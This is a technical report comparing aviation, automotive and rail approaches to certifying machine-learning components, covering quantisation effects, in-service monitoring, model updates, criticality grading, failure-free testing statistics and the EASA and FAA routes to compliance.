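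A developer who followed only ED-324 could produce a well-tested runway model without considering how the pilot learns that its output is uncertain, or how an attacker might tamper with its training images. The Concept Paper is the obvious supplement on the pilot's role. For security, EASA points to AMC 20-42, its existing guidance on security risks to aircraft, which developers would adapt to machine learning.

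### Why the installed model needs its own tests

The computers used for training store each weight with many digits, and engineers often round the weights to save memory and computing time on board. Each rounding error is tiny, but rounding can still change the model's decision.

Suppose the last step of the runway camera multiplies each of three image features by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The system reports a runway if the score is at least 0.500.

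| Feature value | Trained weight | Contribution | Rounded weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.3096 | 0.34 | 0.3060 |
| 0.8 | 0.264 | 0.2112 | 0.26 | 0.2080 |
| 0.2 | −0.096 | −0.0192 | −0.10 | −0.0200 |
| Score | | 0.5016 | | 0.4940 |
| Decision | | Runway | | No runway |

No weight changed by more than 0.004, yet the installed model misses a runway that the trained model detected. A real network has many layers, and errors from one layer can grow or cancel out in the next.

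The total error rate may not show such changes. In the proportional test set of 10,000 images, the trained model missed 118, including 20 of the 200 haze images. Suppose that after rounding, it misses 15 more images in haze and 15 fewer in clear air. The total is still 118, but the miss rate in haze has risen from 10% to 17.5%.

The Concept Paper's implementation objectives require the developer to set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs (IMP-01), identify each conversion or optimisation and assess its effect (IMP-04), and verify that the model has kept its important properties (IMP-06). The developer must then repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the installed version (IMP-08 to IMP-10).

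A tolerance of 0.01 on the score would accept the example above, since the score moved by only 0.0076. A developer should therefore also limit the number of changed decisions, and count them separately for difficult conditions such as haze.

EASA mentions reduced precision in two places, which can confuse a row-by-row comparison. It lists quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) under LM-06 as an optimisation that may affect behaviour, and it lists the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, among the optimisations allowed during implementation. The rounding in the example changes the model's decisions, so it belongs under LM-06. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite only LM-06 for the move from the training computer to the aircraft, so a reviewer who relies on their summary would miss most of the relevant objectives.

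The suggested robustness tests for the trained model include adversarial cases, but those for the installed model under IMP-10 include only edge cases, corner cases and inputs from outside the ODD. This gap is small, but rounding can change how a model responds to an adversarial input, so it would be sensible to repeat the adversarial tests on the installed model.

Timing can differ too. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second travels 35 metres in half a second, so a correct position that arrives that late is out of date. IMP-01 therefore covers delay and worst-case running time. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance doesn't account for some features of graphics processors, including complex interference between tasks, and expects these processors to need their own guidance.

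The other documents have the same aim but give less detail. Under ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, developers test the model again after integrating it into the system, which should expose a serious loss of performance. But a system test may miss a small change if radar or another component compensates for the camera. Comparing the two models on the same images, as the Concept Paper recommends, would show the change directly.

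### Monitoring in service

In service, the system has to recognise when it receives inputs the developer did not plan for. Under EXP-04 to EXP-07, it indicates its confidence in its output and monitors whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits.

EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. If haze rises from 2% to 10% of approaches at the airports an airline serves, every image may still be inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks only ranges will raise no alarm. But the camera's average miss rate rises from 1.18% to 1.9%, which uses up most of the margin below a 2% limit even though the model hasn't changed.

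SA-02 and SA-03 deal with such trends. The developer decides in advance which data to record, which metrics to follow, how often to evaluate them and what values should trigger action. The record also has to help the airline check whether its crews are using the system safely, the manufacturer look for drift and unexpected behaviour, and accident investigators reconstruct what happened. Only accident investigation needs a crash-protected recorder.

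In Issue 2, SA-02 cites EXP-04-2 for the list of recorded data, but the list is under EXP-09-2. Copying the reference into a trace table would repeat the numbering error.

UL 4600 has a close counterpart, safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. If the claim is that the camera misses no more than 2% of pedestrians, and it misses 3% in the field, the claim is false and the maker has to correct the product or the argument. AMLAS has developers monitor whether the assumptions about the system and its environment still hold, and ISO/PAS 8800 continues safety work after release. This is probably the strongest agreement between the fields, because documents with rather different origins all treat approval as depending on assumptions that may later fail.

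ED-324 covers the constituent's safe response to inputs that the model can't process, but not the pilot's response to an alert.

### Updates and models that keep learning

EASA distinguishes four types of change to an approved model and lists the objectives that apply again for each, so a developer who makes a change does not always have to repeat all the work.

| Change | Example | New data work | Training and testing | Installed model |
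|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Use at another airport | Yes, for changes in the ODD | LM-04 to LM-15 | IMP-02 to IMP-11 |
| Application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| Development environment | Newer version of the training software | None expected | LM-01 to LM-15 | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| On-board platform | New computer | None expected | No change expected | IMP-01 to IMP-11 |

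The final checks that the data, learning and implementation work is complete (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12) apply every time. The developer can take credit from the previous project for objectives that need no new work.

A developer who updates the training software has to revisit more objectives than one who changes the on-board computer, because new training software can produce different weights, while a new computer should run the existing ones. But if the new computer needs coarser rounding, the model's behaviour may change and the developer may have to return to the learning process.

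ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a similar process of retraining, revalidation and reapproval, but without the same list of objectives for each type of change. Under UL 4600, the maker works out which claims in the safety case the update affects. These claims can involve more than the model, such as the instructions given to passengers or maintenance staff.

The documents differ most in how they treat models that change their own weights while in use. LM-02 includes a confirmation that the system can't do this, and EASA currently won't accept applications that can. SAE International and EUROCAE limit ED-324's first issue to models that have finished learning before deployment, which they present as a way to reduce risk. AMLAS also covers only models trained offline. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and intends to begin with learned AI.

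UL 4600 is the exception. Its machine learning provisions cover changes to learned behaviour after deployment, which the maker must show do not compromise safety. This leaves room for such changes, but the maker still has the difficult task of justifying a model before its final form exists.

Many cars that appear to "learn" are not learning in service in the European aviation sense, because their models stay fixed between updates. A maker might collect images from its fleet, retrain the model at its own site and send the new weights to every car once a month. In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE regard a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or not, which implies that each new set of weights needs its own evidence. The work needed for every release would make a monthly schedule hard to sustain for aircraft unless most of the testing were automatic.

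### What Proposed Issue 3 adds

Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, a 239-page draft that EASA has yet to complete, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains the main ideas.

Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because the model learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. A model learning to taxi an aircraft might practise in a simulator, gaining points for staying on the centre line and losing them for braking abruptly. No one labels the correct actions, and the situations the model encounters depend partly on its earlier actions. An assessor therefore has to examine the simulator, the practice scenarios and the reward as well as any recorded data. Even with an accurate simulator, a reward that gives too much weight to speed could teach the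 model to take corners too fast. In the draft, the first V of the W-shaped process includes managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data.

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. Unlike an ordinary program, it uses a reasoning engine that combines stored facts and rules in ways nobody wrote out line by line. For example, one rule might tell a system to divert to the nearest airport after an engine failure, while another forbids landing on short runways. The developer has to establish what the system will do when the nearest airport has only a short runway. The draft therefore introduces assurance for the knowledge base, alongside learning assurance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also covers large language models, and allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation.

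Under advanced automation (Level 3), the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. At Level 3A, a remote supervisor steps in when the system raises an alert, and at Level 3B there is no human supervisor. One option the draft proposes is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the work of an attentive human supervisor. The second system must itself recognise dangerous situations, and must not fail in the same cases as the first, as two camera networks trained on the same images might if both missed the same wet runway.

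The draft also proposes a "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction in its assurance level, within firm limits and subject to a governance board at EASA. Developers could gather experience through "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside normal operations to collect data.

UL 4600 has covered autonomous products, including road vehicles, since its first edition in 2020, so aviation is the later field to address advanced automation. UL 4600 asks for a single safety case, while EASA adds objectives for particular techniques and for the human role. EASA also suggests that authorities ask early on who remains responsible for the decisions of a Level 3 system. A car maker would have to settle the same question before removing the driver.

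The closest counterpart for reinforcement learning is the 2025 extension of AMLAS, which applies to any field. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles broadly, but its lifecycle is organised around data sets, so it is less suited to a model that learns in a simulator. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of ED-324, and EUROCAE lists a separate gap analysis with a target date of June 2027.

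The automotive documents give no guidance on symbolic AI as specific as the draft Concept Paper's. A car maker could include a knowledge-based route planner in a UL 4600 safety case, because the standard does not depend on one technology, but would have to work out what counts as a complete and consistent knowledge base. The Concept Paper could help with that, although it has no regulatory force for road vehicles.

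## Comparing levels of criticality and the rigour each demands

An authority will expect much more evidence for a model that guides an aircraft onto the runway than for one that recommends a cruising altitude. To set the amount of evidence required, each field grades the harm a failure could cause and attaches development tasks to each grade. These grades are separate from EASA's Levels 1 to 3, which describe how much people stay involved.

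### How each field grades harm

In aviation, engineers list what could go wrong with each function and class the effect as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without safety effect. The five classes correspond to development assurance levels (DALs) A to E. Severity depends partly on the crew's ability to cope, so a failure that only adds to the pilots' workload gets a lower grade than one they can't handle.

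*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a simplified hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft that uses a camera to help it land. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic (DAL A), an erroneous latitude is hazardous (DAL B), and a failure to detect the runway is only major (DAL C). The runway detector contributes to the position estimate but gets a lower level, presumably because satellite positioning, the instrument landing system and a health monitor provide checks on its output.

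Under ISO 26262, car makers combine three factors: severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability by the driver or other road users (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). They use a table in the standard to convert these into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

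Controllability can greatly change the grade. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and compares that system with a simple lane-keeping assistant. If the assistant jerks the wheel violently, no driver can control the car, so the maker needs an ASIL D safeguard, such as a limit on steering force. If the car drifts gently, the driver will probably correct it, so quality management usually suffices. A system that lets the driver look away can't rely on the driver to correct the drift.

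Rail and general industry use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. According to Hussain and colleagues, SIL 1 and 2 in rail correspond to a risk of casualties, and SIL 3 and 4 to a risk of at least one death. The level determines the methods. For example, EN 50128 recommends dynamic software analysis, which examines a program as it runs, at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

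### Why the grades don't convert

The table gives the highest hourly rate associated with each grade.

| Field | Grades, strictest first | Highest rate per hour | What the rate applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DAL A, B, C, D | 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ | Each failure condition, averaged over flight hours |
| Road | ASIL D, C, B | 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷ | Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |
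| Rail and industry | SIL 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ | Dangerous failures of the safety function |

The ASIL B figure is only a recommendation, and ASIL A has no figure. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has a second scale for functions that rarely have to act, based on the probability that they fail when needed. SIL 4 corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and SIL 1 to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. Werling and colleagues reproduce both scales in a table but mislabel the SIL column "ASIL".

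One of their examples shows how far apart the grades can be. In a traffic jam, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the automated car's lane about once every 50 operating hours. If the car doesn't react, it always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. Werling and colleagues allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, so the probability p that the car fails to react must satisfy

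0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁹, which gives p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Under ISO 26262, the classes are S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. Under IEC 61508, the dangerous failure rate is 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. An engineer who treated ASIL B as equivalent to SIL 2, because each is the second-lowest of four levels, would accept a rate 10 to 100 times too high. The inputs are illustrative, but the mismatch doesn't depend on any unusual value.

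Part of the reason is that ISO 26262 has an acceptable level of risk built into its table, while users of IEC 61508 can set their own. Werling and colleagues point out that this causes problems for manufacturers trying to show that an automated car is safer than a human driver. The human accident rate differs between motorways and city streets, but the level built into the table stays the same. More hours of use per year can raise the exposure class and therefore the ASIL, even though the comparison with a human driver is unchanged. ISO 26262 also grades each hazard separately, while a comparison with human drivers depends on the total risk from all hazards.

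In aviation, the assurance level depends mostly on severity. A rare situation that would be catastrophic normally still leads to DAL A, whereas in a car, rarity alone can lower an S3, C3 hazard from ASIL D to ASIL A.

### An assurance level is not a failure rate

The DAL sets how rigorously the developer has to work. The target associated with DAL C, at most one failure in 100,000 hours, applies to the failure condition, such as the loss of runway detection, and not to the software alone, because hardware and sensors may also contribute. A developer who follows the DAL C process produces plans, reviews and test records, but none of these yields a failure rate.

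The fields accept the lack of a failure probability for conventional software because, as Werling and colleagues note, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. The standards rely instead on methods that worked in past projects. The lack is harder to ignore for trained models, because a developer can complete every task in the process and still have a model that misses a measurable share of runways. Durand and colleagues therefore ask the developer both to follow a process suited to the DAL and to calculate the model's probability of failure over its operational design domain. They report that EASA considers such a calculation necessary but not sufficient.

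The ASIL figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out. Meeting the 10⁻⁸ figure for ASIL D therefore does not limit how often a neural network processing camera images fails to detect a pedestrian when the hardware is working correctly.

Targets are also easy to miscompare when their units differ. Durand and colleagues give their DAL C runway detector a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, while the usual limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The two are equivalent for a ten-hour flight with one approach, but on a one-hour cargo flight, 10⁻⁴ per approach is ten times the hourly limit.

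### How much failure-free testing would be enough

The most direct way to obtain a failure rate is to run the system and count. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs a test so long that a system with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

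e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

The last column below assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 470,000 hours for a rate of 10⁻⁵.

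Even these figures assume that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, that the test hours have the same mix of conditions as service, that someone notices every failure and that the system doesn't change. Most of these assumptions are harder to justify for machine learning. The runway camera fails far more often in haze, so hours flown in clear weather provide little evidence about hazy approaches, and retraining changes the system under test.

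The independence of the test data matters just as much. The certification set that Durand and colleagues describe has 3,488 images from nine flights. If a model made no errors on 3,488 independent images, the developer could claim a miss rate below 0.09% per image. But images from the same landing are much alike. If each flight counts as one trial, nine flights without a failure show only that the model fails on fewer than about 28% of approaches. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per approach would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

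Durand and colleagues avoid this by estimating the failure probability in simulation, with an algorithm that concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure. Simulation requires far less flying, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the assumed frequency of each condition. They propose flight tests at selected points to check the simulator. Their demonstration, which they deliberately stopped after 33 iterations, gave an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the target. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better.

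Published test counts can also differ because they use different statistical methods. For the blocked-lane example, Werling and colleagues say a maker would need about two million successful trials to support a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They use an average estimate, so the number of trials is the reciprocal of that probability. A 95% bound would require about six million trials.

### Aviation's limits on machine learning

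SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of ED-324 to DAL C, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems, so a developer whose hazard assessment leads to a higher level can't use the standard. The committee presents the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Within this limit, the objectives and required documents still vary with the effect of a failure on safety. EASA takes a similar position in the Concept Paper and does not expect to accept machine-learning constituents at DAL A or B at first.

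The testing figures support the same conclusion. A large programme could gather 300,000 hours of testing for a major failure condition, but no manufacturer could gather 30 million before a product enters service.

The limit applies to the part that contains the model, which may have a lower criticality level than the function it supports. In the analysis by Durand and colleagues, the DAL C runway detector supports a position function at DAL B. A developer can therefore use a trained model in a more critical function if other equipment limits the effect of the model's errors, such as a missed runway. The assessor has to check that the other equipment won't fail in the same conditions, as a second camera would in fog.

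### What existing software standards allow at Level D

Developers of low-criticality systems may not need a new standard. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, a study from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed each objective in the existing aviation standards. They found that a developer could meet every applicable objective for a Level D model with standard activities and methods.

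The finding depends on how the developer organises the work, and the model has to learn offline and keep its weights fixed in service. Engineers write textual requirements for the model's behaviour, then train it as part of system development, before the software process begins. The software team receives the trained network as a design to implement. In DO-178C terms, the textual requirements count as high-level requirements and the network as low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues borrow this arrangement from existing guidance on model-based design.

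This works because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D. So the developer doesn't have to trace individual weights to a purpose or show that the tests cover all the behaviour the network encodes. The developer still has to test the program against the textual requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, as for any other software. The rest of the system, such as the operating system, follows DO-178C as usual.

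The classification of a network's weights is open to challenge. They seem to fit well in DO-178C's category for data files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, but the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, even at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network, so they treat the weights as part of the design. An applicant would be wise to agree the classification with the authority early.

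The study analyses the standards' wording, and the team didn't take a model through certification. It shows that the standards don't block such a model, but not that they make it safe. Training happens outside the software process, so no DO-178C software objective covers whether the training images include wet runways. That question falls to the system standard, ARP4754A, whose objectives treat the model as a black box. This may be acceptable for a minor failure condition. The cruising-altitude function that the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on is a practical example of low criticality.

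The argument fails at Level C, where DO-178C has 62 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D, and where low-level requirements, traceability and structural coverage all apply. ED-324 is therefore most useful at DAL C, where it still applies but the older standards no longer work for a trained model.

### Classes of technology and use in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives an example of classifying AI by what it does and how well existing methods can deal with it, rather than setting a highest permitted SIL. The example has six categories for what the AI does. The full text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national adoption.

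| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | Emergency braking based on a camera network |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates part of a controller |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't | Offline support tool |
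| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect influence | Planner that changes how often a safety system must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Software confined to a sandbox |

The second question sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify other methods for the rest. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components from several classes. For example, the ordinary code that multiplies a network's matrices belongs to Class I, while the deep learning model it runs more likely belongs to Class II or III.

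The scheme has no route for Class III at levels A1 to C, whatever the SIL. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts apply to any class, and the model may keep learning in service. At the other levels, the model must finish learning before it enters service, as in ED-324.

The scheme would put a system at A1 in Class II in the same cell whether its SIL was 1 or 4, so a developer needs the SIL as well. The line between Class II and Class III depends on judgement and can change over time. An unchanged network could move to Class II when someone develops an adequate method for its application. Comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the planned successor's examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

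### What ISO/PAS 8800 does instead

ISO/PAS 8800 has no counterpart to the DAL C limit. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) outlines a draft of the standard in which the developer instead argues from the AI's safety properties that no unreasonable risk remains. The ASIL still comes from ISO 26262, and ISO (2024) includes a section on applying that series to AI systems.

Werling and colleagues observe that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 do not vary with the integrity level. Developers of ASIL A and ASIL D functions start from the same guidance and decide for themselves how much more rigour ASIL D requires. A car maker can therefore use machine learning in a highly critical function without waiting for a new standard, but the assessor has no list of minimum methods for each level like the one in EN 50128.

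Werling and colleagues' more serious criticism is that the guidance is vague about how to divide the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle among its parts. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, because the developer starts with targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. ISO 21448, on which ISO/PAS 8800 depends, suggests such a division for self-driving cars, but they find it unclear about the method. Aviation has an established hazard analysis for this step, which Durand and colleagues used to set a target for their runway detector.

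The problem is smaller for driver assistance. If one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours is acceptable because the driver will correct it, the maker can demonstrate that rate for the whole car with about 3,000 failure-free hours and needn't divide it among components.

For cars without that fallback, Werling and colleagues propose giving each hazardous scenario a share of the total risk and designing redundant sensors to meet it. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the probability that at least two fail together is

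p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the complete system without using knowledge of its design would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same average estimate. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared cause, such as heavy spray, blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the combined probability of failure would be about ten times higher. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in this first calculation, and their full method includes an analysis of dependent failures.

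They then simulate each scenario with the measured sensor errors, speeds and braking delays. For the blocked lane, their example gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the rate they assume for human drivers across all scenarios combined. In the simulation, the car's speed contributes most to the risk, so they limit how much faster it may travel than traffic in the next lane. Engineers can also use the model to find which sensor needs improvement and by how much, and so set the component targets that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes.

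Werling and colleagues also want the standards to link ASILs explicitly to failure probabilities, as in IEC 61508, with a separately chosen level of acceptable risk. They want the rules on redundancy changed too. ISO 26262 lets a maker meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent ASIL B elements, but only if each could meet the requirement alone. A sensor channel known to miss some pedestrians can't do that, so each channel has to keep the original ASIL even when the combination is very reliable. They suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

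BMW used the framework to develop and gain approval for its own system, which is better evidence than a theoretical proposal. However, that system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and a city would have many more scenarios to identify and divide the risk among. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of scenarios, even for the traffic jam.

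## Comparing the means of compliance

Suppose a company builds a camera system that detects masts, cranes and other aircraft ahead of a helicopter, and claims that it misses few obstacles. An assessor can't approve a claim that vague, so the company specifies that the detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles within one kilometre, in the conditions listed in the ODD. On a test set of 3,000 separate encounters, it misses 18, or 0.6%. From this result, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 0.9%.

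Whether this is enough depends on the route to compliance. The documents offer four.

| Route | Documents | What the company hands over | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled development | EASA Concept Paper, ED-324 draft | Plans, data records, reviews and test reports | Whether the evidence meets each objective |
| Safety case | AMLAS, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that leads from the claim down to the evidence | Whether the argument holds |
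| Measured properties | The FAA's six characteristics | Requirements and results for the deployed system | Whether the results meet the requirements |
| Process audit | LNE scheme | Access to procedures and records | Whether the company works as the scheme requires |

### Evidence of a controlled process

Under the Concept Paper, the 0.6% result meets one of dozens of objectives. The company also has to show that it set the 1% limit before training, kept the test encounters out of the training set, controlled the labelling and repeated the tests on the installed model. If nobody reviewed the labels, the labelling objective is unmet, however good the result is. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly describe ED-324 as an objective-based process for controlling development.

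Process evidence can reveal errors that don't show up in a test result. For example, 2,000 of the 3,000 encounters might come from flights that also supplied training images. If the detector missed 2 of these and 16 of the 1,000 from new flights, the total would still be 18, but the miss rate on new flights would be 1.6%, well above the limit. An assessor would find this only by checking where the images came from.

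This kind of evidence is weaker for trained models because authorities have almost no service experience to support it, whereas they have decades of experience with hand-written software.

### A safety case

AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each of its six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. A pattern is a diagram of linked claims with blanks for the details of the product. In the verification pattern, the company fills in the 1% requirement and cites evidence that the model meets it, from tests, formal proofs or both. In a side argument, the company explains why the assessor should trust that evidence, for example because a separate team collected the encounters. Other patterns cover whether 1% is the right limit and whether the training data suit it. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the component.

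Because UL 4600 covers the whole product, the company's safety case also has to cover what happens after a miss, who maintains the camera and how the company will learn of failures in service. UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate. It has long lists of topics, graded from mandatory to recommended, that the company has to address or, where the grade allows, justify leaving out. An independent assessor checks the safety case against these lists. A car maker with a similar detector would argue under ISO/PAS 8800 that a 1% miss rate leaves no unreasonable risk. Whether that argument holds depends on the hazard analysis for the vehicle.

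This route suits unusual products because the developer chooses the evidence, but it relies heavily on the assessor's skill. A safety case for the helicopter could look complete and still overlook power lines because nobody labelled them as obstacles. The AMLAS patterns and the UL 4600 lists make such omissions less likely. Still, two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same argument is convincing, and neither document sets a numerical threshold that would resolve the disagreement.

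### Measured properties of the deployed model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for each system and then show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table below matches each characteristic to the closest EASA objectives.

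| FAA characteristic | Evidence for the obstacle detector | Closest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Outputs agree closely with the labels in the data | LM-09 |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside and outside the ODD | LM-09, LM-13 |
| Expected error | A miss rate of about 0.6% in use | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9% | LM-04 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the image changes slightly | LM-12 |
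| Data completeness | Data that cover all valid input values | Data management objectives |

The FAA uses "precision" to mean agreement between the model's output and the expected output. In machine learning, the word usually means the share of reported objects that are real. If 1,000 obstacles appear and the detector reports 505 objects, of which 500 are real, its precision in the machine learning sense is 99%, even though it missed half the obstacles. The FAA's definition would count those misses.

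The FAA also uses "unintended behaviour" to mean outputs produced when the input is outside the ODD. Software engineers normally use the term for anything a program does that no requirement calls for, including under ordinary conditions. If the detector reports a tree as a crane on a clear day, well inside the ODD, this counts as an error in intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. A count of "unintended behaviours" prepared for one authority may therefore leave out cases that another reader expects.

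Each of the six FAA characteristics has a counterpart in the Concept Paper, which also covers topics the FAA's list doesn't, such as repeatable training (LM-11) and explanations for pilots.

### Audit of the company

For the obstacle detector, an auditor applying the LNE scheme could check that the company has procedures for choosing performance measures and for keeping test data separate from training data, and that its engineers follow them. The resulting certificate would not state the detector's miss rate.

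*MLEAP Final Report*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reports that LNE has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI products since 2008, and dates the working group that wrote the scheme to December 2020. One audit can cover every product a company makes, which helps a buyer choose between suppliers. In aviation, such an audit could at most support part of an application. The closest match is the chapter on organisations in the Concept Paper, where EASA covers staff competence and design organisations.

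### EASA and FAA practice

EASA started with general guidance, and the FAA started with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, call these approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up". EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020. The FAA began examining AI systems around 2021 or 2022, met with industry to learn what early applicants needed, and published its own roadmap in 2024.

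For a company applying today, the two approaches are closer than those labels suggest, because both authorities settle the details project by project. EASA does this through special conditions and certification review items, and the FAA through issue papers. The main difference is who writes the first draft. EASA bases its demands on the objectives in the Concept Paper, so the obstacle detector's developer can read them years in advance, including some that there is no settled method for meeting. The FAA starts with a white paper from the applicant and negotiates from there. That suits a simple function, since the evidence can be simple too, but the applicant can't know at the start what the FAA will accept.

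Both authorities grant a lower assurance level only if the safety assessment justifies it. It is not enough that the network is a small part of a larger system.

The FAA objects that the ED-324 draft emphasises development processes more than evaluation of the deployed product. The concern is reasonable, because there is little experience to show that a careful training process leads to safe behaviour. However, the example of the shared flights shows that a measured miss rate means little unless somebody controlled the test data, so it also depends on process. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which an assessor can't judge by examining the deployed model alone. SAE International and EUROCAE told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that their draft takes a "performance-based approach", with requirements set at system level. The draft also includes tests of the finished constituent,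 so the disagreement is about how much weight to give those tests.

Some of the friction may come from different uses of the term "learning assurance". At a workshop in Paris, FAA specialist Trung Pham divided responsibility for a trained model among four groups. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025) makes the developers of the training software responsible for learning assurance, and the developers of the model responsible for its function and behaviour. The people who implement the model are responsible for the software on board, and the applicant is responsible for the safety of the aircraft. EASA's "learning assurance" covers the work of the first two groups and part of the third. If an applicant reports that learning assurance is complete, an FAA reader might take this to mean only that the training software is sound.

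In 2022 the FAA published a report on joint research with the Swiss company Daedalean, which flight-tested a neural network for landing guidance. According to Daedalean, one of the two goals was to evaluate whether the European W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent for future certification policy.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list three conditions EASA has for recognising ED-324: the standard must continue to apply to both aircraft and air traffic management, it must cover models and constituents from end to end, and it must reflect a wide range of industry practice based on several use cases. The August 2025 draft appears to meet the first two. The third is harder to judge until the committee publishes its delayed report on use cases.

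EASA also worried that ED-324 would arrive too late to support its rulemaking under the AI Act. This has partly happened. EASA issued its first proposal before the standard was ready, and EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in June 2026. If the standard is published at the end of the year, it could support the second proposal.

If the authorities don't converge, an applicant may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could rule out machine learning for some products. They recommend that the authorities accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and run joint pilot projects. Until then, they advise companies to build modular components that can satisfy whichever authority is stricter on each point.

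### What MLEAP found when it tried the methods

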